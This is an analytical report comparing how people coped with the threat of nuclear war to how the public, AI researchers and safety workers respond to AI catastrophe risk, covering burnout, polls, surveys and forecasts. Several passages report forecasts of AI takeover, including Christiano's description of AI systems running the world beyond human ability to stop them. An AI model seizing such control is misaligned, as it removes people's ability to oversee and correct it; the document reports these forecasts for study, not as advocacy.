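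### Feeling effective and feeling responsible

Some people find a danger easier to bear when they are working on it. According to Greenberg and Rodriguez, respondents said their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the problem, and a couple complained that the survey had no option for saying the work had improved their mental health.

Peace activists gave similar accounts in *The experiences of nuclear peace activists*, a New York University study. Most had been afraid of nuclear war when they first became active, but their fear later diminished. All of them believed their efforts were effective in preventing a war.

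Believing they could make a difference may have calmed the activists. But people often join a movement when they are most afraid, and many would have become calmer anyway. Those who decided their efforts were useless had probably quit before anyone could interview them.

Another problem is that feeling ineffective is one of the three parts of burnout, so any study that uses the full definition will find less burnout among people who feel effective, whatever the cause. A fair test would measure whether people who feel effective when they start are less likely to become exhausted later.

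The rival view is that feeling responsible for the outcome wears people down. Rodriguez said her own guilt and cycles of overwork came partly from thinking she might be one of the few people who could make a difference, and that it would be more accurate to think of herself as playing a small part.

Feeling effective and feeling personally responsible are hard to separate because they tend to occur in the same people. Darland's activists scored higher than the others on both. For *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior*, Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr (1992) surveyed 140 adults about the arms race and another 140 about the environment. In both surveys, believing that particular tactics work and feeling morally responsible each helped to distinguish activists from other people. Greenberg thinks feeling effective can lead people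 to feel responsible, since they tend to feel responsible only for things they can affect.

A person can believe that a movement is effective without believing that it depends on her. One of the million people who marched in New York in June 1982 could believe that the march mattered and know that it would have gone ahead without her. But in a field with about 1,100 full-time staff, a researcher may be the only person working on her problem, so nobody will work on it if she takes a month off.

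I therefore expect responsibility to weigh more heavily on AI safety researchers than it did on most peace activists, though nobody has measured this. People are probably best protected when they feel that the group's work is useful and that the group could manage without them for a while.

It may also help to value the work for its own sake, as the activists in the New York University study did. They said that present problems caused by nuclear weapons motivated them more than the damage a future war might do. A campaigner who wants military money spent on schools can make some progress this year, but someone whose only goal is to prevent extinction may never know whether she succeeded.

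### What people have tried

Joanna Macy, a scholar of Buddhism and an activist, made the best-known attempt to help antinuclear activists. In the late 1970s she began running workshops on despair, in which participants told each other what they feared for the world and grieved over it together before discussing what to do. Her reasoning was close to Lifton's. She thought people shut out their pain about the world because they were afraid it would overwhelm them, and that expressing it would free them to act.

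If Fiske is right that most people are not hiding great fear beneath their calm, the workshops had little to offer the general public. They made more sense for activists, some of whom clearly did feel dread. Many people found them moving, and Macy later adapted them to environmental problems. But nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of whether they prevented burnout, and how people feel at the end of an emotional weekend is a poor guide to how they will feel in six months.

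Greenberg's advice is more practical. He reads one news story a day, and suggests that people who work on AI choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. He compares constant checking to the habits of a friend who is afraid of flying. The friend studies the weather before every flight and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe when he checks. An AI catastrophe may be a real danger, unlike a commercial flight, but reading every post about AI doesn't make one less likely.

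He also recommends behavioral activation, in which people schedule activities they used to enjoy and do them whether or not they feel like it. It is an established treatment for depression, but that doesn't show it works for burnout, and a person who is exhausted from doing too much may need to do less. Greenberg was promoting a self-help book that came out the same day as the podcast.

Ordinary therapy may need some adjustment. A common exercise in cognitive behavioral therapy is to write down the evidence for and against a frightening thought. This works well for someone who thinks a friend hates her because he hasn't replied to a text, but Greenberg points out that it is less useful for someone who has spent years studying the evidence on AI and still finds it alarming. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent some researchers from telling an outside therapist exactly what is troubling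 them.

Rethink Wellbeing runs CBT groups in which participants support each other with guidance from a peer. Its operations lead says that results from earlier groups, made up of effective altruists and other ambitious people, suggest a gain of four to eight productive hours a week. That would be a large gain from a cheap program, but the estimate needs a comparison group, because people tend to sign up for help when they are at their worst and many would have recovered somewhat without it. Rethink Wellbeing could create one by offering places by lottery whenever too many people apply.

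More therapists may not solve the problem if few people seek help. One coach who has served this community for almost five years said that only about a dozen people had ever asked about coaching, not counting contacts at conferences. People who feel guilty about taking an evening off may feel just as guilty about spending an hour a week on therapy or coaching.

If short contracts cause much of the strain, longer ones should relieve it without anyone having to ask for help. A funder could test this quite cheaply. It could use a lottery to decide which equally promising applicants get two years of funding and which get six months, then give all of them, including those who leave the field, Maslach's questionnaire every six months.

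## How far the nuclear findings apply to AI

Using the nuclear studies to predict how people will react to AI relies on an analogy. An AI catastrophe today, like a nuclear war in 1983, would end most plans. Experts disagree about both, and one person can hardly influence either. If those features explain how people responded to the threat of nuclear war, people who expect an AI catastrophe should respond in much the same way.

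Some of the nuclear findings probably depend only on these features. Someone who thinks she may not live to retire has the same reason to spend her savings whether she fears nuclear war or AI, and someone who thinks nothing can be done has the same reason not to protest. Other findings may depend on facts about nuclear war that aren't true of AI, such as that it could have been over in an afternoon and that hardly anyone expected to gain from it. The analogy also assumes that the people who fear AI are similar to those who feared nuclear war.

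### What the public expects

The share of Americans who seem to expect extinction depends largely on the question asked. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters polled around the start of June thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 63 percent of 2,064 adults polled in September saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17 percent who called it almost certain. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of that month that 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival".

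All three results could describe the same public. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could report a moderate risk and some concern, and still say that extinction isn't likely. However, the September polls followed widely reported warnings from AI researchers, so part of the difference may be a real increase. Some of Quinnipiac's respondents may also have been thinking of terrorists, since respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33 percent).

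Polls that repeat a question are a better guide to change. In 2023, YouGov found that 46 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. MarketingProfs reports that the figure was 36 percent by late 2024. Concern fell while AI was improving quickly, much as concern about nuclear war fell in the 1960s while the arms race continued. Concern about AI has since risen among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent are now concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the share of conservatives has stayed at about 45 percent.

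YouGov surveys people who have signed up to an online panel. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves such polls out of its comparison because they can be badly wrong. In one of them, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3 percent did when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, so its 73 percent is probably the most reliable of these figures, although its question was also the easiest to agree with.

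People's answers about AI can be hard to reconcile. In the October 2025 survey, 53 percent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity and 61 percent thought it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025), so at least 14 percent must have said both. An AI that never surpassed human intelligence could conceivably destroy humanity, but many of these people had probably never compared the two ideas.

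The closest parallel with the nuclear surveys is that few people treat the danger as a leading issue. Only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues, and even among those who thought extinction likely, fewer than one in ten did. The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because a voter who is behind on her rent may rank prices and health care first and still be afraid of AI.

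### What AI researchers expect

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers.

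O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that asking researchers for a probability hides how uncertain they are. In the summer of 2024 they invited almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers to take a survey, and they analyzed 4,260 responses. When respondents were asked for the one thing about AI that worried them most, only 3 percent named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent. Eighty-seven percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

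The two surveys are compatible, although O'Donovan's team presents the 3 percent as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation, because it is already here. She would resemble the adults of the 1980s who thought a nuclear war quite possible but seldom worried about it. When people can name only one worry, they will often choose a certain harm over a small chance of a much worse one.

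Both surveys are also old. O'Donovan's paper came out in March 2026, but its answers are more than two years old. The 2025 survey that sorted experts into "tool" and "agent" clusters is more recent but covered only 111 people. Nobody seems to know what a typical AI researcher expects after the advances of 2026.

### People with much higher estimates

Some prominent people put the risk far higher. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto on November 9 by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would run the world and ordinary people could no more stop them than they could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

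A week later, Christiano said on a podcast that the risk of AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put the risk at about 50 percent over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. That is about 21 percent a year, compared with about 1 percent a year for the one-in-three lifetime chance of nuclear war that people gave in Pittsburgh. Christiano was speaking for himself, not for the board.

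The AI Futures Project's November forecast is about what AI will be able to do. Lifland and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By then, as they define the term, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human ones without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They think companies are not on track to make such systems safe, but someone could accept their dates and still expect companies to solve the safety problem in time.

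The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 also gave high estimates. Before the talk, the median estimate among the 89 people who completed both surveys was between 40 and 60 percent, and the mean was 50.5 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5 percent from 2023, because respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and most of those who chose to attend were presumably already worried. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote the study.

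Most of this audience had not devoted their lives to the problem, and only ten called themselves experts. Before the talk, people's estimates had little to do with how much they knew. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates after the event, which lasted about an hour, and none lowered them. Of the ten experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. A newcomer's estimate of 50 percent can evidently change a lot in one evening, so a high estimate does not always indicate deep commitment.

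A committed group is more usefully defined by what people do, so here it means people who think an AI catastrophe is fairly likely and have built their work, or much of their free time, around it. They are a tiny share of the 27 percent of voters who think extinction is likely. The nuclear studies of ordinary citizens are a poor guide to them.

### Sudden war and gradual harm

A nuclear war could have killed most people in large cities within hours of the first warning. AI might also do its damage suddenly, if a system seized control. But people could instead lose control over many years, as companies and governments left more decisions to machines, and smaller accidents might happen first.

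The nuclear finding that public interest fades within weeks would apply less well to AI if the harm were gradual. *The Day After* aired on a single evening, and no attack followed to keep people thinking about nuclear war. If AI systems kept causing visible accidents, each one would remind people of the danger. The 1950s campaign against nuclear testing would then be a better precedent than the fear of war, because fallout kept turning up in milk and governments could stop it by ending the tests.

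The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI already affects most. This hints that people react when harm is near. But they may also get used to gradual change, especially if each step is small and convenient.

The calculation about saving also assumed that the catastrophe would make money useless at once. Someone who expects ten years of unemployment and disorder before the end has a reason to save more, to have something to live on during those years. Expecting a gradual catastrophe rather than a sudden one could make people more or less willing to have children. Climate change is gradual, and 39 percent of the young people in Hickman's survey said it made them hesitant to have children, but a slow danger also gives parents more good years with them.

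### A danger with benefits

Many people who fear AI also hope it will bring benefits such as cures for disease, whereas people in the 1980s had no such hopes for nuclear war. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have expected both. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey in which 41 percent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public.

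People can expect both catastrophe and great benefits from AI, which weakens the link that Diamond and Bachman found between despair and poor mental health. A woman who sees a 30 percent chance of extinction from AI and a 40 percent chance of cures for most diseases may be frightened, but she also has much to look forward to. Expecting catastrophe should therefore be a weaker sign of hopelessness with AI than it was with nuclear war.

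AI's possible benefits also give people a reason not to campaign against it. They have to weigh the risk a campaign might remove against what they would lose if it delayed a cure or a raise. Most citizens stood to lose nothing like that from a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, and about 77 percent of Americans supported one.

Support for slowing AI looks lower in some polls and just as high in others. In the September poll that The Express Tribune describes, 48 percent agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31 percent wanted it to continue for the benefits. A Quinnipiac University poll offered four options. In that poll, 30 percent chose stopping the development of powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent chose slowing down. Many people apparently want slower development without giving up the benefits, an option they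 don't have when a poll offers only pausing or continuing.

### Dates that can pass

Pollsters in 1983 usually asked about nuclear war within ten years or a lifetime, so a year without war was almost no evidence against people's expectations. The forecasts of late 2026 are much easier to check, because people will be able to see whether a superhuman AI researcher has arrived by the end of 2027 and whether an AI takeover has happened by November 2029.

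People may still misread what a missed date means. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) seven months after publication, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still put more than half of the total probability on later years. If AGI has not arrived by January 1, 2028, a reader who took the title as a deadline would conclude that the forecast had failed, even though the forecasters had thought AGI more likely than not to arrive after 2027.

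When a predicted date passes without a catastrophe, people should still become somewhat less afraid. Suppose a woman thinks the yearly risk of an AI takeover is equally likely to be 30 percent or 1 percent, so she puts next year's risk at 15.5 percent. If three years pass without a takeover, by Bayes' rule she should give the 30 percent view only a 26 percent chance of being right, and her estimate of the yearly risk should fall to about 9 percent. She should be much less alarmed, but still worried. An American in 1983 who was equally torn between a 2 percent and a half-percent yearly risk of nuclear war would have learned almost nothing from three years without one.

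The nuclear finding that people cope by deciding the danger isn't imminent applies less well when forecasts say an AI catastrophe will come soon. Such forecasts may also make political action feel more urgent, as Billet's finding about people who think the end is near suggests. But if the predicted dates keep passing without a catastrophe, people who believed the forecasts may lose interest faster than antinuclear activists did.

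Nuclear surveys can't show how people react when a predicted date passes without a catastrophe, because hardly anyone named a date. Studies of failed prophecies are more relevant, although the believers were far more certain than most AI forecasters. Researchers could learn a lot by asking a few thousand people now about their estimates, savings and moods, and asking the same people again in early 2028 and early 2030.

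### People who work on the danger

Most antinuclear activists had other jobs and thought about nuclear war for a few minutes a day, whereas many of the people most worried about AI work on it full-time. Some also have much more influence over AI than an activist writing to her senator in 1983 had over nuclear weapons. Christiano, for example, sits on the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. He argues that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one.

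The finding that worry is usually infrequent applies less well to people who study AI risk at work, because they can't easily forget it. Kokotajlo said in a post that he felt fear, sadness and anger when he shared the AI Futures Project's November forecast, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A single post is weak evidence, but his feelings seem to be a response to the forecast rather than the source of it.

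Burnout is also harder to predict, because full-time workers get less rest from the subject than part-time activists but may feel more effective.

Working in technology doesn't by itself make people fear extinction. In March 2026, YouGov found that 43 percent of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41 percent of all Americans. Safety researchers are a minority of the industry, and they may have entered the field because they were already worried. Comparing them with the public would therefore mix the effects of the work with those of temperament.

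People also respond differently to a warning from someone who sells the technology they're warning about. Few people suspected the antinuclear movement of using its warnings to market nuclear weapons. The Express Tribune reports that about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

### Jobs and daily use

Seventy percent of Americans think AI is likely to reduce the number of jobs, according to a March survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Nuclear war, by contrast, threatened jobs only because it threatened workers' lives. The Boston Fed's survey of workers' saving plans suggests that people who fear for their jobs may change their finances for reasons unrelated to extinction.

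Studies of schooling and mental health have the same problem, so they are comparable with the nuclear studies only if they include separate questions about catastrophe.

Job losses could also bring more people into politics than the threat of nuclear war did. A translator who has lost half her clients to AI has a concrete grievance and a union that might help. She would add to the crowd at a march against AI, but her presence wouldn't be evidence that fear of extinction moves people to act.

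People also use AI every day. SmarterArticles reports that in the October 2025 survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This familiarity does not reassure everyone. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 48 percent of daily users are worried about AI.

YouGov found in 2023 that people who often used AI tools were more concerned about AI ending the human race than people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70 and 69 percent, so the frequent users weren't simply more anxious about everything. They may have become more concerned after seeing what AI could do, or people who follow the news about AI may be more likely to try it.

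Fiske's explanation is that people seldom worry about nuclear war because it is abstract and rarely on their minds. This explanation is weaker for AI, which many people use daily. But using a chatbot for help with an email does little to remind them of extinction. The low ranking that voters give AI suggests that familiarity with the technology hasn't yet made its worst dangers feel close.

### Predictions

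The predictions below cover the public and the committed group. Those marked "AI data" rest on at least a rough measurement of the effect in people's responses to AI. Those marked "nuclear data" apply a nuclear finding to AI, and those marked "guess" rest mainly on theory or anecdotes.

| Outcome | Group | Prediction | Basis | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | Public | Most people who think extinction likely won't treat it as a leading concern | AI data | Most of them name it, without prompting, among their main worries |
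| Worry | Committed | They will worry more often than outsiders who give the same probability | Nuclear data | Both groups worry equally often |
| Saving | Public | Expecting extinction will lower saving slightly | Nuclear data | People who expect it save as much as others with the same income and job prospects |
| Saving | Committed | Those who expect catastrophe within ten years will save much less for retirement | Guess | Their pension records match those of similar engineers outside the field |
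| Life plans | Public | Few will give up education or children because of extinction | Nuclear data | Over ten years, people who expect it study less or have fewer children than others who wanted the same |
| Life plans | Committed | Many will change careers, but few will give up having children | Guess | They have far fewer children than similar people who wanted as many |
| Action | Public | Far more people will support slowing AI than will campaign for it | AI data | At least half of the supporters join a campaign or protest within a year |
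| Action | Committed | People who think catastrophe preventable will do more than those who think it inevitable | Nuclear data | Belief in prevention doesn't predict who acts later |
| Judgment | Public | Stated risks will change greatly with the wording of the question | AI data | The same people give consistent risks for five years, twenty years and a lifetime |
| Judgment | Committed | Forecasters will move their dates later when progress is slow | AI data, from a few forecasters | Dates pass without the expected advances, and most leave their forecasts unchanged |
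| Burnout | Public | Fear of extinction won't cause burnout in people who don't work on it | Guess | Workers in other fields burn out more often after they come to expect extinction, with no change in their jobs |
| Burnout | Committed | Burnout will be about as common as in similar research jobs | Guess | Safety researchers score clearly worse on Maslach's questionnaire than other AI researchers with similar hours and contracts |
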